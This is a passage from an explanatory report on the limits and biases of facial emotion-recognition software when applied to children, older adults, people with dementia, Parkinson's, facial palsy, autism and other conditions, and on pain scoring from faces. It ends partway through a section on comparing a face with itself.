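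An annotator might label a photograph of a tense Black boy "angry" and one of a white boy with the same expression "neutral". Most images in AffectNet have a single annotator, so there would usually be no second label to contradict the first. RAF-DB's forty votes per face would correct one person's odd judgement, but not a tendency that most of the voters share. Its weighting could even strengthen that tendency, because a procedure that rates annotators by how well they agree with the rest may treat someone who labelled the Black boy "neutral" as unreliable.

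During training, the network learns to use any image feature that helps it predict the labels. If annotators choose "angry" more often for Black faces, those features will include skin colour and face shape, even if nobody intended it. If such a model then drafts labels for the next dataset, as AI models increasingly do, that dataset will inherit the bias.

An audit that uses the same kind of labels may not detect any of this. In a hypothetical example, annotators label 100 Black and 100 white children, all of them calm, and wrongly label 12 of the Black children and 6 of the white children "angry". The table shows how two imaginary programs would score against those labels.

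| Program | Score on Black children | Score on white children | Calm children it calls angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the annotators exactly | 100% | 100% | 12 Black, 6 white |
| Reads every child correctly | 88% | 94% | None |

The biased program looks perfectly fair, and the correct one appears to be worse at reading Black children.

The mimicry method of Brooks and colleagues is a partial remedy. People from six countries copied randomly assigned expressions, and every copy of an expression received the same label in training, so skin colour could not help the network predict the label. The method works only for expressions that people can copy on request, and the labels still record what observers see. Testing whether a program mistakes Black children's fear or boredom for anger would require children who can say what they felt, and enough of them to compare groups.

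## Why systems built on adults misread children

Software trained on adults can misread a child in two ways. It may mislabel an expression that any adult would recognise, an error that better training can reduce. Or it may label the expression as an adult would and still be wrong about what the child feels, because children's faces don't always match their feelings in the way adults expect. The reasons for this mismatch change with age. Babies can't hide distress, but their faces look much the same for different kinds of distress. By age ten, children have learned when to hide their distress, so it may not show on their faces at all.

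### What a baby's face distinguishes

The experiments on babies that Barrett and colleagues reviewed mostly did not find a distinct facial expression for each emotion. If such expressions were present from birth, babies should show them most clearly, because they can't yet mask or fake them. In one experiment, researchers tried to frighten 11-month-olds in the United States, China and Japan with a growling toy gorilla head, or to anger them by restraining their arms. Observers judged from the babies' body movements that they were frightened or angry, but the babies made the same facial movements in both situations.

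A 2002 experiment put about 150 one-year-olds through a series of events meant to provoke particular emotions. When the researchers held the babies' arms still to make them angry, 24 per cent made the expected angry face, 54 per cent made the face associated with surprise and 25 per cent the one associated with joy. Some babies made more than one. A masked stranger, meant to frighten them, produced the joy face in 56 babies and the fear face in 20, fewer than the 29 who made the fear face when their arms were held.

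Some of the babies may have enjoyed the mask. The researchers chose events they thought would upset a baby, but a one-year-old can't tell them how it felt. This is a problem for developers, who would need to know which babies were frightened before using their faces to train a system.

Some of a baby's expressions have purely mechanical causes. Opening the mouth also raises a baby's eyebrows, which produces the "surprised" face when nothing surprising has happened. A baby who tries to lift her head to look at something pulls her brows together at a slant, as in the "sad" face. Newborns raise their cheeks while drowsy or asleep because of brainstem activity, and they may wrinkle their noses at sweet liquids as well as sour ones.

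Barrett and colleagues conclude that a baby's face, together with cries and body movements, reliably signals distress, interest and arousal to carers. To adults, narrowed eyes make a crying baby look more upset and a smiling baby look happier. Telling a distressed baby from a contented one would therefore be a more realistic task for a monitor than telling anger from fear. Researchers have built separate tools that detect action units in infants, and Hallmen and colleagues note that others have used the output to infer how infants feel. However, detecting a lowered brow doesn't show that a baby is angry.

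### How often children make the expected face

Children start to make adult-like expressions after their first birthday, but not consistently. In one study reviewed by Barrett and colleagues, researchers filmed families at home for four days and picked out situations likely to make a child angry, such as squabbles with a sibling or a parent's refusal. The children raised their voices in 42 per cent of these situations, whined in about 21 per cent and scowled in 16.2 per cent. The researchers suggested that children do what works, and a parent can ignore a scowl more easily than a whine.

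The 16 per cent figure may be too low for children who really were angry, because homework and reprimands also counted as anger situations and some of the children may have been bored or sulking. But a laboratory study of seven- to nine-year-olds arguing with their mothers about chores and bedtimes found a similarly loose link between faces and emotions. A camera without a microphone would miss much of what an angry child does.

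Stronger events seem to produce more of the expected facial expressions. *Faces in the wild* (2020) used 60 YouTube videos of children aged four to seven playing an online maze game when a frightening face suddenly filled the screen. Undergraduates rated the children's emotions from everything except their faces, and coders separately recorded the facial movements. The ratings were highest for fear and surprise, and the children showed more facial expressions of those two emotions than of any other. But fewer than half of the children made the full textbook expression.

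This gives some support to the idea that fear has a typical face, and the rate could be well above the 22 per cent that the pooled experiments on adults found. But parents choose which videos to post, and they probably prefer the most dramatic reactions. The prank also frightens and surprises a child at once, so it can't show whether fear and surprise produce different faces.

### When children learn to hide a feeling

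Researchers often study masking by giving a child a disappointing present and filming the reaction. *Children's spontaneous emotional expressions while receiving (un)wanted prizes* summarises the results. Children between three and five tend to show their disappointment, while older ones smile politely whether they like the present or not. The ability to manage expressions develops most between eight and eleven, and at around ten children seem to understand why an expression is or isn't appropriate.

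These ages are averages, and some four-year-olds already try to hide disappointment with a smile, girls more than boys. Upbringing matters too. In a comparison described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Chinese preschoolers suppressed their facial expressions more when they were disappointed, yet were more likely to say they felt bad. Software that judged them by their faces would have rated them the less unhappy group.

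In a 1986 study by Gnepp and Hess, summarised by the textbook publisher Macmillan, children heard stories and predicted what the characters would say and how their faces would look. Their understanding of when to control emotional expression grew from first to fifth grade, roughly ages six to eleven, and then levelled off. They understood rules about speech better than rules about faces, and rules that protect someone else's feelings better than rules that serve the child's own interests. For a few years, a child may know to say "thank you" without knowing to look pleased. The five-year-old boy who smiles at the nurse before his injection is young to be hiding his feelings deliberately, but if he is smiling to please her, he is following the kind of rule that children understand first.

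### Five models tested on children

Hallmen and colleagues tested whether software can at least recognise the expressions children make. They ran the five open models whose AffectNet scores appeared earlier, all trained almost entirely on adults, on four sets of children's photographs. The team kept each model's own method of preparing images but used the same labels and scoring procedure for all five. The table gives the share of images each model labelled correctly, with the number of images in brackets.

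| Model | RaFD (80) | ChildEFES (158) | NIMH-ChEFS (533) | CAFE (1,192) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoNet | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| EmotiEffLib | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| DDAMFN++ | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| OpenFace 3.0 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| LibreFace | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

RaFD consists of clear studio poses. NIMH-ChEFS shows 10- to 17-year-olds looking at the camera or away from it, and CAFE shows children aged two to eight with open or closed mouths. Every model did worse on CAFE than on RaFD. Scores on the harder sets are even lower when every emotion counts equally, regardless of how many pictures it has. EmoNet's score on NIMH-ChEFS, for example, drops from 0.67 to 0.46 when calculated this way, as a macro-F1.

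Those results don't prove that the models read children worse than adults. EmoNet and LibreFace scored higher on CAFE than on AffectNet's mostly adult faces, and DDAMFN++ scored about the same. Untrained adults choose the expected label for only 66 per cent of CAFE's faces on average, barely more than the best model. AffectNet's labels are noisier than CAFE's, so comparing scores on the two sets isn't a fair test of whether models read children better or worse. Hallmen and colleagues say that their design doesn't isolate the effect of age. Isolating it would require photographs of adults and children taken under the same conditions.

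On average, the five models labelled 56 per cent of CAFE's fearful faces as "surprise" and only 38 per cent as "fear". People also have trouble telling these expressions apart. *Mapping How Dynamic and Static Fear and Surprise Expressions Are Recognized* notes that the two share several features, and that seeing a face move helps people recognise surprise but not fear. The confusion matters on a ward because an alert system would probably treat fear as distress and surprise as harmless.

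### Open mouths

The models labelled 69 per cent of CAFE's closed-mouth faces correctly but only 46 per cent of the open-mouth ones. Part of that gap arises because CAFE, according to Hallmen and colleagues, includes surprise only with a closed mouth, so any model that answered "surprise" for an open-mouth face was wrong. When they compared the same emotions with the mouth open and closed, the gap shrank to between 10 and 21 percentage points, depending on the model.

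In about two-thirds of the mistakes on open-mouth faces, the models answered "surprise". The team traced these mistakes to AU26, the action unit for a dropped jaw. Among the third of faces with the least jaw drop, an average of 7 per cent of the models answered "surprise". This rose to 21 per cent in the middle third and 51 per cent in the top third. Parted lips (AU25) had a weaker association with that answer. The jaw measurements came from LibreFace, one of the models tested, so its errors could have affected the result. However, OpenFace's measurements gave almost the same correlation (0.49, compared with 0.50 for LibreFace).

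The likely explanation is that dropped jaws rarely appeared in the training data except on faces labelled "surprise". Children drop their jaws when they talk, shout and cry. A model trained on such data could therefore label a wailing toddler "surprised", although posed photographs can't show how often that would happen.

Video of children reacting spontaneously was harder still. On LIRIS-CSE, a set of clips with six possible labels, a program that answered "happy" every time would have scored 0.34 without detecting any distress. The five models scored between 0.30 and 0.42, so at least one did worse than that. On the other video set, EmoReact, the team measured how often a model gave a higher score to a clip that showed a given emotional state than to one that didn't. Guessing would give 0.5. The models averaged 0.54 to 0.62, and happiness was the only state they detected appreciably better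 than chance.

These models classify each frame separately, then combine the results by vote to label the clip. Most frames of a spontaneous reaction are neutral or in between expressions. Picking the frame with the most facial movement didn't help, because the child was usually talking or turning their head in that frame. Software that follows movement over time may do better, but the audit didn't include any.

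### Differences between groups of children

Among the ethnic groups in CAFE, accuracy was lowest for South Asian children, at 0.53, compared with 0.61 for white children and 0.60 for Black children. All five models scored below their own average on South Asian children. But there were only ten of these children, so a few who posed oddly could account for much of the difference, and Hallmen and colleagues call the finding exploratory. The models' mistakes on this group were also more scattered than their mistakes on faces with open mouths, with 43 per cent "surprise", 20 per cent "disgust" and 15 per cent "anger". The team suspects that the training data contained too few South Asian faces, but hasn't tested this.

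The near-equal scores for Black and white children are better evidence, at least against the idea that the models simply fail on darker skin. But the models could still be unfair, because they could be equally accurate for both groups and make different kinds of mistakes about each. When trainee teachers misread children's faces, they saw anger more often in Black children. If a model mostly mistook one group's expressions for anger and the other's for surprise, a school would treat those mistakes very differently.

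Accuracy was slightly higher (by 0.06) when children looked at the camera, but a child on a hospital ward has little reason to do so.

### Finding the fault in the last layer

A model can fail on children because its features don't capture the relevant details of their faces, or because its final layer, which turns features into labels, assigns the wrong labels to features that do. Hallmen and colleagues tested this with a linear probe. They froze the rest of each network, so its features stayed the same, and replaced the final layer with a new one trained on CAFE pictures of 108 children. They then tested it on pictures of 46 other children.

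A made-up example with two features shows how this can change the answer. Suppose a frightened girl's face has a score of 1.0 for an open mouth and 0.8 for a tense brow. The table shows how two final layers would score it:

| Final layer | Surprise | Fear | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on adults | 2.0 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 2.16 | 1.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 1.80 | Surprise |
| Retrained on children | 1.2 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.36 | 1.0 × 1.0 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.20 | Fear |

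Both rows use the same features, but the new layer gives less weight to the open mouth as a sign of surprise and more to the brow as a sign of fear. This reweighting was possible only because the network already detected the brow.

The models scored between 0.48 and 0.66 on the 46 children with their original final layers, and between 0.75 and 0.91 with the new ones. OpenFace 3.0 started lowest, at 0.48, and rose to 0.86. Much of the error therefore comes from the last layer, as Wang also found for older adults' faces.

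It is less clear that the children's age causes the errors. A new final layer learns whatever separates the categories in its training pictures, including how the photographers coached and lit their subjects. This may partly explain why the best model reached 0.91 while untrained adults reach 0.66, since the model had trained on 108 other children from the same collection and the adults had not. Running the same test on an unfamiliar set of adult photographs would show how much of the gain is unrelated to age.

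### A remedy that doesn't travel

Given this diagnosis, a possible simple fix is to retrain only the last layer. Hallmen and colleagues did this with AffectNet's pictures of adults and pictures from the child collections, giving each picture of a child ten times the weight. Compared with retraining the last layer on adults only, this raised accuracy on new children by 0.21 to 0.27 on CAFE and by 0.13 to 0.28 on NIMH-ChEFS, and lowered accuracy on adults by at most 0.015. On ChildEFES, accuracy improved for only three of the five models.

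The repair also raised EmotiEffLib's accuracy on open-mouth faces in CAFE from 0.49 to 0.85 and cut the share it wrongly called "surprise" from 0.38 to 0.07. Most of the gain came from the first 10 to 25 children, each of whom contributed about eight pictures. Retraining a deeper part of the network as well took more work and gave a smaller gain (0.80 on CAFE instead of 0.865).

But little of the improvement carried over to other collections. When the team retrained the final layer on three of the four child collections and tested it on the fourth, DDAMFN++ gained about 0.05 on average and OpenFace about 0.04. EmotiEffLib gained almost nothing, and EmoNet and LibreFace got worse, with LibreFace losing 0.18 on NIMH-ChEFS. The features for a given expression had shifted in a different direction in each collection, so the boundaries learned from one set of children didn't fit the next.

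A general "child mode" that a company could add to its product therefore seems unlikely to work. The four collections differ in age range, camera and instructions, and the audit can't show which difference matters most. A preschool and a children's ward would each need labelled pictures of their own children, taken with their own cameras, and might need new pictures after moving the cameras.

Valence scores have a similar weakness, which retraining the final layer for emotion categories doesn't fix. Engineers use the term domain shift for a fall in accuracy on people or conditions unlike those in the training data. EmoNet's agreement with observers on valence, measured by the CCC, was 0.68 on AffectNet, 0.22 on the children in EmoReact and 0.21 on a different set of adult videos. The drop was just as large for adults, so the children's age can't be the main reason for it, but it would still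 be a serious problem for anyone using the scores to monitor a child. It is also harder to fix, because the available child collections lack the detailed valence labels that training would need.

### What a higher score would still leave out

Suppose a children's hospital collects labelled pictures of 25 young patients to train a model. If the hospital asks them to pose, it gets the faces children make when someone says "look scared". The model could then score 100 per cent on other posed pictures even if none of the children in them was afraid.

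If a hospital collects footage of real procedures, someone has to decide what each child was feeling, and they would probably label a boy who smiles at the nurse "happy", even if he was in distress.

Experienced staff might not label such pictures correctly. In *Caregiver accuracy in detecting deception* (Boerner, Chambers and colleagues, 2013), parents, paediatricians and paediatric nurses judged children's expressions of pain. Nurses were more accurate overall than parents, but all three groups were less accurate on genuine pain than on faked or suppressed pain. Their labels would therefore have been least reliable for the children who most needed help.

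Some of the children could label their own pictures by reporting how they feel. A seven-year-old can point to how scared she is on a drawn scale, preferably before her parents praise her for being brave, which could change her answer. She may still understate her fear to be polite, since children understand the rules about what to say better than the rules about which expressions to show.

Hallmen and colleagues warn that a model's output doesn't establish what a child feels, and that nobody should rely on it to diagnose or punish a child or to decide what a child can access. They also want any system tested on the population it will be used with. Testing one on babies would require evidence from outside the face, such as whether a baby stops crying when fed or held.

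## Older people and people whose condition changes the face

Parkinson's disease can make a person's expressions harder for software to read. The face may move less than it once did, which leaves a camera little to detect. It may also move differently, for instance with one corner of the mouth lagging behind the other. And the software may have been trained on so few similar faces that it misreads even ordinary expressions. More training pictures can help with unfamiliar faces, and perhaps with unusual movements, but they can't help the software detect a feeling that the face doesn't show.

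### Healthy older people

Wang tested five open models on FACES, a collection of 2,052 studio photographs of 171 adults. Each person posed a neutral face and five emotions, twice each. All five models were less accurate on people aged 69 to 80 than on people aged 19 to 31, by 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 92.0 to 78.2 per cent for the most accurate model, QCS trained on AffectNet, and from 61.5 to 46.8 per cent for the least accurate, NLA trained on RAF-DB.

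The 154 people who rated the photographs were also less accurate on older faces, by 8.6 percentage points. Older raters had no advantage with faces of their own age. The table shows how accuracy changed from young to older faces, in percentage points. It excludes the models' "surprise" output because the raters didn't have that option.

| Expression | Models trained on AffectNet | Models trained on RAF-DB | People |
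|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −60.7 | −9.7 | −11.3 |
| Fear | 0.0 | −37.3 | −1.9 |
| Disgust | −1.3 | −30.5 | −13.1 |
| Anger | +2.2 | −18.7 | −11.4 |
| Sadness | −10.5 | −1.3 | −12.8 |
| Happiness | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| All | −11.7 | −16.3 | −8.6 |

The models trained on AffectNet recognised more than 90 per cent of young neutral faces but only about 31 per cent of older ones. They labelled 62 per cent of older neutral faces sad or angry. Even when at least nine in ten raters had correctly identified an older face as neutral, the models misread it 56 per cent of the time. A resident's face is at rest for most of the day, so a model like this could label her sad or angry for hours when she is neither.

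The models trained on RAF-DB would instead be more likely to miss that she was frightened. They were much worse at recognising fear on older faces than on young ones, whereas human raters were only slightly worse. The models' confidence scores were also less reliable for older faces. The average gap between confidence and actual accuracy was 0.10 to 0.20 on young faces and 0.18 to 0.33 on older ones. Ignoring low-confidence readings would therefore be a poor safeguard.

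Commercial products have had the same weakness. In *Age Bias in Emotion Detection*, Kim, Bryant and colleagues tested Amazon Rekognition, Face++, Microsoft Face and Sighthound on the FACES photographs in 2019 and 2020. All four were least accurate on older adults, at no more than 68 per cent. Kim and colleagues contrast this with human judges who were at least 95 per cent accurate, but in the ratings Wang used, people were only 76 per cent accurate on older faces. Wang's two AffectNet models were about 78 per cent accurate, so they are roughly as accurate as people on average, even though they mislabel most older neutral faces.

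### Why the models misread older faces

Wang measured how far each face had changed from the same person's neutral photograph. Among faces that had changed by similar amounts, the models misread older ones 1.3 to 2.4 times as often as young ones, so weaker expressions don't explain the gap.

Differences in movement explain some of the drop in accuracy on older faces. Wang used software to track 68 points on each face and compared the average direction in which they moved in young and older people, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was 0.93 to 0.99 for anger, disgust, fear and happiness but only 0.63 for sadness, so older people posed sadness noticeably differently. A simple classifier that used only the positions of the points also lost 8.3 percentage points of accuracy on older faces, even when trained on older people. It had no information about skin texture, so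 wrinkles can't be the whole explanation.

Most of the gap comes from the models' last layer. Wang retrained only that layer, on photographs of either 36 young people or 36 older people, then tested both versions on people in neither training set. Training on young people left an age gap of 11 to 21 points, while training on older people cut it to 4 points or less. Training on an equal mix of the two groups gave 76 to 94 per cent of the improvement on older faces.

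This experiment is better evidence about age than the similar one on children's faces. Both versions of the last layer were trained on pictures taken in the same studio, with the same camera and instructions, so only the age of the people in the pictures differed. But Wang trained and tested on a single collection of posed photographs. The similar fix for children's faces barely worked on new collections, so this one may not work on a care home's own video.

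Wang does not establish why the original last layers performed so poorly. The obvious possible cause is a shortage of older faces in the training data. The labels may also be wrong, because human raters also had trouble with older neutral faces. If AffectNet's annotators mistook drooping mouth corners for sadness, adding more older faces labelled in the same way would train the models to make the same mistake.

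### Dementia

Dementia can cause software to make errors before it judges the expression, when it locates points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. *Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Populations* (Taati, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) found that software located these points less accurately in older people with dementia than in cognitively healthy ones. *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection* (Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) extended the comparison to seven programs and to faces seen from the side. It used pictures of 44 healthy older adults and 42 people with dementia in long-term care, taken while they rested and while a physiotherapist moved them to find painful areas.

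Asgarian and colleagues counted a result as correct if the average error was within 5 per cent of the face's diagonal. A program called FAN-2D succeeded on 82 per cent of front-view pictures of healthy people and 62 per cent of front-view pictures of people with dementia. For FAN-3D, the figures were 72 and 51 per cent. The gap between the two groups was larger around the mouth, eyes and nose than around the jaw and brows. Retraining the programs on pictures that included people with dementia improved results for both groups, but the gap remained.

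Both groups were old, so age can't explain the gap. The study doesn't show the cause, but missing teeth, medication and stronger grimaces are all possible causes. The programs tested are now old, and newer ones need the same test. Replacing the last layer would be a poor fix for this kind of error, because the software misplaces the mouth before that layer receives any features.

### Parkinson's disease

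Doctors call the reduced facial movement of Parkinson's disease hypomimia, or "masked face". It affects up to 70 per cent of patients and can appear early in the disease. People have long read feelings into it. *The Story behind the Mask*, a review of the condition, quotes the neurologist William Gowers, who described the typical face as "anxious and fixed, unchanged by any play of emotion".

For *Facial emotion expressivity in patients with Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease*, Cannavacciuolo, Paparella and colleagues (2023) filmed 24 people with Parkinson's, 24 with Alzheimer's and 24 healthy people of similar age as they posed six emotions and a neutral face. Fifteen neurologists then chose one of seven labels for each picture. They correctly identified 48 per cent of the expressions of people whose faces moved fairly normally and 34 per cent of those of people with hypomimia (reduced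 facial movement). Guessing would have been right about 14 per cent of the time.

The neurologists made more mistakes with the patients' expressions than with the healthy people's, but they were just as confident. People with Alzheimer's were as hard to read as people with Parkinson's, which matters in care homes because staff may not expect dementia to affect the face. The results split by hypomimia are less certain than these figures suggest, because the neurologists agreed only slightly better than chance on how severe each person's hypomimia was. The team filmed patients before their morning medication, and the patients' faces may move more later in the day.

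Parkinson's also changes how the face moves. In *Interaction- and asymmetry-aware facial blendshape analysis for objective quantification of Parkinsonian hypomimia*, Koyak, Menzel and colleagues (2026) used an app to record 34 people with the disease and 36 without as they made facial movements on request. Given one person from each group, their best model scored the person with Parkinson's higher about 83 per cent of the time. A model that considered only the size of the movements did so 75 per cent of the time. The patients' mouths moved less evenly, and the outer ends of their brows sat slightly higher at rest.

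Emotion software treats raised outer brows as one sign of surprise. The difference was small, and the study didn't test whether it would change an emotion label. But it suggests that software could miss distress in the woman in the care home because her face barely moves, and could also mistake the resting position of her brows for an emotion.

### Weakness on one side of the face

A stroke can weaken one side of the face and reduce its expression, as *Is There a Difference in Facial Emotion Recognition after Stroke* notes. Direct tests of emotion software on stroke patients are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from facial palsy caused by damage to the facial nerve. That damage can affect the whole side of the face, while a stroke usually spares the forehead because it receives signals from both halves of the brain.

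Büchner, Penzel and colleagues (2024), in *Facing Asymmetry*, photographed 36 healthy people and 36 patients with palsy on one side of the face as they imitated expressions. In an analysis focused on happy faces, a group of models averaged 97.4 per cent accuracy on the healthy people and 58.3 per cent on the patients. The team used a different camera for each group, which could explain some of the difference.

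To isolate the effect of asymmetry, the team generated 200 artificial faces and reduced the movement on the left side in steps, keeping identity, lighting and pose the same. All 17 models gave lower scores to the intended expression as the face became less symmetrical. The largest effect was on one model's score for surprise, which changed by an average of 3.7 percentage points per step, or about a third of the scale over the nine steps between a half-frozen face and a fully symmetrical one. One of the designs, DDAMFN++, was much less affected. Most of its scores changed by less than half a point per step.

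Any share that "happy" loses goes to other labels, so a patient's lopsided smile may be classified as contempt or sadness. People make similar mistakes. According to *Facial Emotion Recognition in Patients with Post-Paralytic Facial Synkinesis*, conversation partners attribute negative emotions to patients with facial palsy even when the patients smile.

Scores can also fail to reflect a real improvement. *Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Symmetry and Emotions in Facial Palsy Patients* (Müller, Zeier and colleagues, 2025) followed 11 patients who received botulinum toxin to relax overactive facial muscles. Three weeks later, their faces were more symmetrical and they reported better social well-being, but FaceReader's emotion scores for posed expressions had not changed significantly. Müller and colleagues suggest that the injections made expressions more even but also weaker, and that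 the two effects cancelled out. With so few patients and no comparison group, the study could easily have missed a modest change.

### Schizophrenia and depression

Some people with schizophrenia show little emotion on their faces, which psychiatrists call flat or blunted affect. In the 1990s, the psychologist Ann Kring and her colleagues showed emotional film clips to people with and without the diagnosis. The patients showed less facial movement but reported feeling about as much emotion as the others. Some antipsychotic drugs also stiffen the face, much as Parkinson's disease does, so a patient's expression may become flatter after a change of prescription even if their mood hasn't changed.

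Facial software on a ward would therefore probably miss fear in these patients. Comparing each patient's face with how it usually looks helps with differences between cultures, but it would help less here because a very still face changes little. The patient's own words are a better source, and many people with schizophrenia can describe what they feel.

Depression often reduces facial movement too, although some depressed people smile readily in company. Researchers are studying whether facial movement could help detect depression in later life. They treat a still face as a sign of illness, but an emotion classifier may label the same face "neutral", and a carer may assume the person is content. In an 80-year-old, the stillness could come from depression, Parkinson's disease, medication or tiredness, and a camera can't distinguish between these causes.

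### Intellectual disability

Intellectual disability has hundreds of causes, and each may affect the face differently or not at all. Prader-Willi syndrome is a rare genetic condition that causes weak muscles, constant hunger and usually mild or moderate intellectual disability. In *Equivocal expression of emotions in children with Prader-Willi syndrome*, Famelart, Diene and colleagues (2020) showed a funny video to 25 children with the syndrome, aged five to ten, while FaceReader scored their faces. They compared these children with 25 typically developing children of the same age and 25 of the same mental age.

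The children's joy scores did not differ significantly from the other groups' scores, but FaceReader also registered other emotions alongside joy. Children with one genetic form of the syndrome averaged 0.028 for fear on FaceReader's scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.011 in both comparison groups. Children with the other main form had higher disgust scores. The team looked closely at the smiles and found that some children stretched their lip corners outwards more than upwards, which is part of the expected facial expression for fear. Others raised the upper lip, as in disgust.

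These scores are so low that they would probably not trigger an alert. The researchers assumed that the children found the video funny and did not ask them. Still, the study shows how a difference in muscle control can slightly raise the "fear" score for a laugh. The researchers also asked the children to pose emotions and coded the results by hand. When asked to look afraid, children with the second genetic form made 8 per cent of the expected facial movements, compared with 26 per cent among children of the same mental age.

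The quality of the children's expressions was not related to their IQ, so a system couldn't correct for the difference based on how severe a child's disability is. Famelart and colleagues note that people close to the children understand most of their expressions, especially in context. A general-purpose model lacks a parent's knowledge of what a particular child's laugh looks like.

### Autism

Much of the research on software and autistic people's faces aims to detect autism itself. Rasool (2026) had a model label the facial emotion in individual frames of 100 home videos, half of autistic people and half of non-autistic people. A second model used the results to classify each video as showing an autistic or non-autistic person. Using automated features alone, it scored a randomly chosen autistic person higher than a randomly chosen non-autistic person 54 per cent of the time, barely better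 than guessing. When human annotators replaced low-confidence facial readings and filled in missing ones, the figure rose to 76 per cent. At the strictest setting, people annotated 60 per cent of the frames.

This study tested the classification of autism, so its results don't show how well a system would recognize distress. The improvement suggests that the automated readings were a weak point, but the study was small and exploratory, and it doesn't show that the human annotators knew what anyone in the videos felt.

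On average, autistic people do worse than others on tests that ask them to recognise emotions in non-autistic faces, and researchers long treated this as a deficit in autistic people. In 2012, the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, and called this the "double empathy problem". Experiments have supported his claim that non-autistic people misread autistic people too. In 2016, Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues filmed people's reactions to events such as hearing a joke or being kept waiting. Observers were worse at identifying the event when the person on film was autistic.

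If most annotators are not autistic, they will label autistic people's faces less reliably than other faces, and software trained on those labels will reproduce the errors. Autistic annotators might do better, but autistic people differ greatly from one another, and an annotator would still be guessing at a stranger's feelings.

Many autistic people also deliberately hide distress, which they call masking. An autistic girl who finds the school canteen unbearably loud may force a smile, copy her classmates' expressions and stop herself from rocking, because she has learned that showing discomfort brings teasing or a reprimand. She may keep this up all day and break down when she gets home. A classroom camera would log her as happy, and that record could count against her parents when they ask the school for help.

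Masking resembles the boy's smile before his injection, but it can last for years and become a habit. Better detection of facial movements wouldn't solve the problem, since the girl really is smiling. A teacher could learn more by asking her somewhere quiet how she feels, and by taking seriously what her parents say about her evenings. Some autistic people have trouble naming what they feel, and others don't speak. Their carers may have to rely on signs particular to each person, such as a man who hums when he is frightened.

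## Reading pain in people who cannot report it

The case for automatic face reading is stronger for pain than for any other form of distress. Babies, sedated patients and people with advanced dementia often can't tell anyone they are in pain, and their carers often miss it. Pain also seems to produce a more consistent set of facial movements than most emotions do, which gives software a fairly definite pattern to detect.

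The problem is best documented in dementia. *Towards person-centered pain management in dementia* cites a review of 25 nursing-home studies in which 10 to 80 per cent of people with dementia had significant pain. That range is too wide to be a useful estimate. The paper also cites a review that found dementia was the diagnosis most often associated with lower prescribing of painkillers in long-term care. In an Australian study, 65.6 per cent of referrals for symptoms such as agitation and aggression involved pain. A man with dementia who hits out whenever a carer lifts his arm may have a sore shoulder but be given an antipsychotic drug instead of a painkiller.

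Staff already have validated checklists for assessing pain in people who cannot report it. The psychologist Thomas Hadjistavropoulos, in a talk summarised in *Symposia Abstracts*, says that care homes don't use them regularly because they lack staff and resources. Ideally, a well-trained observer would watch the patient continuously, but Kunz, Seuss and colleagues (2017), in *Problems of video-based pain detection in patients with dementia*, consider this unrealistic in pain care. A camera could at least watch continuously. It could be useful without matching a skilled nurse, because on a busy night shift the alternative may be no assessment at all.

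### Scoring pain from the face

*Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* (Prkachin and Hammal, 2021) describes a review of 37 studies that compared facial expressions with and without pain. People in pain lowered their brows, tightened the muscles around their eyes, wrinkled their noses or raised their upper lips, and opened their mouths. Patients with clinical pain also closed their eyes. These movements distinguished pain from no pain whether or not people had a cognitive impairment, and newborns make very similar ones.

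The evidence on pain is better than most evidence on emotions because researchers can cause pain. When they apply heat to a volunteer's arm, they know when the pain should start, which they can't know about sadness.

The Prkachin and Solomon Pain Index (PSPI) combines six of the movements into one score:

$$\text{PSPI} = \text{AU4} + \max(\text{AU6}, \text{AU7}) + \max(\text{AU9}, \text{AU10}) + \text{AU43}$$

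AU4 is a lowered brow, AU6 raised cheeks, AU7 tightened eyelids, AU9 a wrinkled nose, AU10 a raised upper lip and AU43 closed eyes. Coders score closed eyes as 0 or 1 and the other actions on the usual scale from 0 to 5. AU6 and AU7 both tighten the ring of muscle around the eye, so the index counts only the stronger of the two to avoid scoring one contraction twice. It also counts only the stronger of AU9 and AU10, so the total runs from 0 to 16.

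Suppose a man winces as a nurse turns him in bed. He lowers his brow (2), raises his cheeks (3), tightens his eyelids slightly (1), raises his upper lip (2) and shuts his eyes (1). His score is 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 8, because the tightened eyelids don't count on top of the raised cheeks. The woman in the care home, whose only visible movement is a slightly lowered brow, would score 2.

The score describes how strongly a face shows these movements. A score of 8 doesn't mean twice as much pain as a score of 4, and two people with the same injury may score very differently. The index also leaves out the mouth, so a patient who cries out gets no points for the open mouth.

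### The checklists nurses use

A checklist covers much more than the face. The American Geriatrics Society lists six kinds of sign: facial expressions, sounds and words, body movements, and changes in how people interact with others, in their routines and in their mental state. Carers use PACSLAC-II, a checklist for older people with limited ability to communicate, to record behaviours such as groaning. It takes less training and time than coding action units.

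PAINAD, another common checklist, takes about two minutes. The observer gives 0 to 2 points each for breathing, distressed sounds, facial expression, body language and how hard the person is to console (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025, *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*). A total of 2 or more out of 10 counts as pain.

Observers using pain checklists can disagree, "consolability" is hard to judge, and a nurse who has just met a patient can't tell whether his routines have changed. But a good checklist covers the face and several other signs, so software that analyses only the face has less information to work with. Stopyn, Moturu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time evaluation of an automated computer vision system to monitor pain behavior*, note that regular use of such checklists leads to better pain care for people with severe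 dementia. A care home could therefore spend money on more staff time for checklists instead of on cameras, and researchers should compare the two.

### Comparing a face with itself

Older faces have creases and asymmetries that software can mistake for expressions. In *Unobtrusive Pain Monitoring in Older Adults with Dementia*, Rezaei, Moturu and colleagues (2021) tried to solve this with a model that compares two pictures of the same person, one with a neutral expression and one to be assessed. A permanent crease between the brows appears in both, so the model can learn to discount it.

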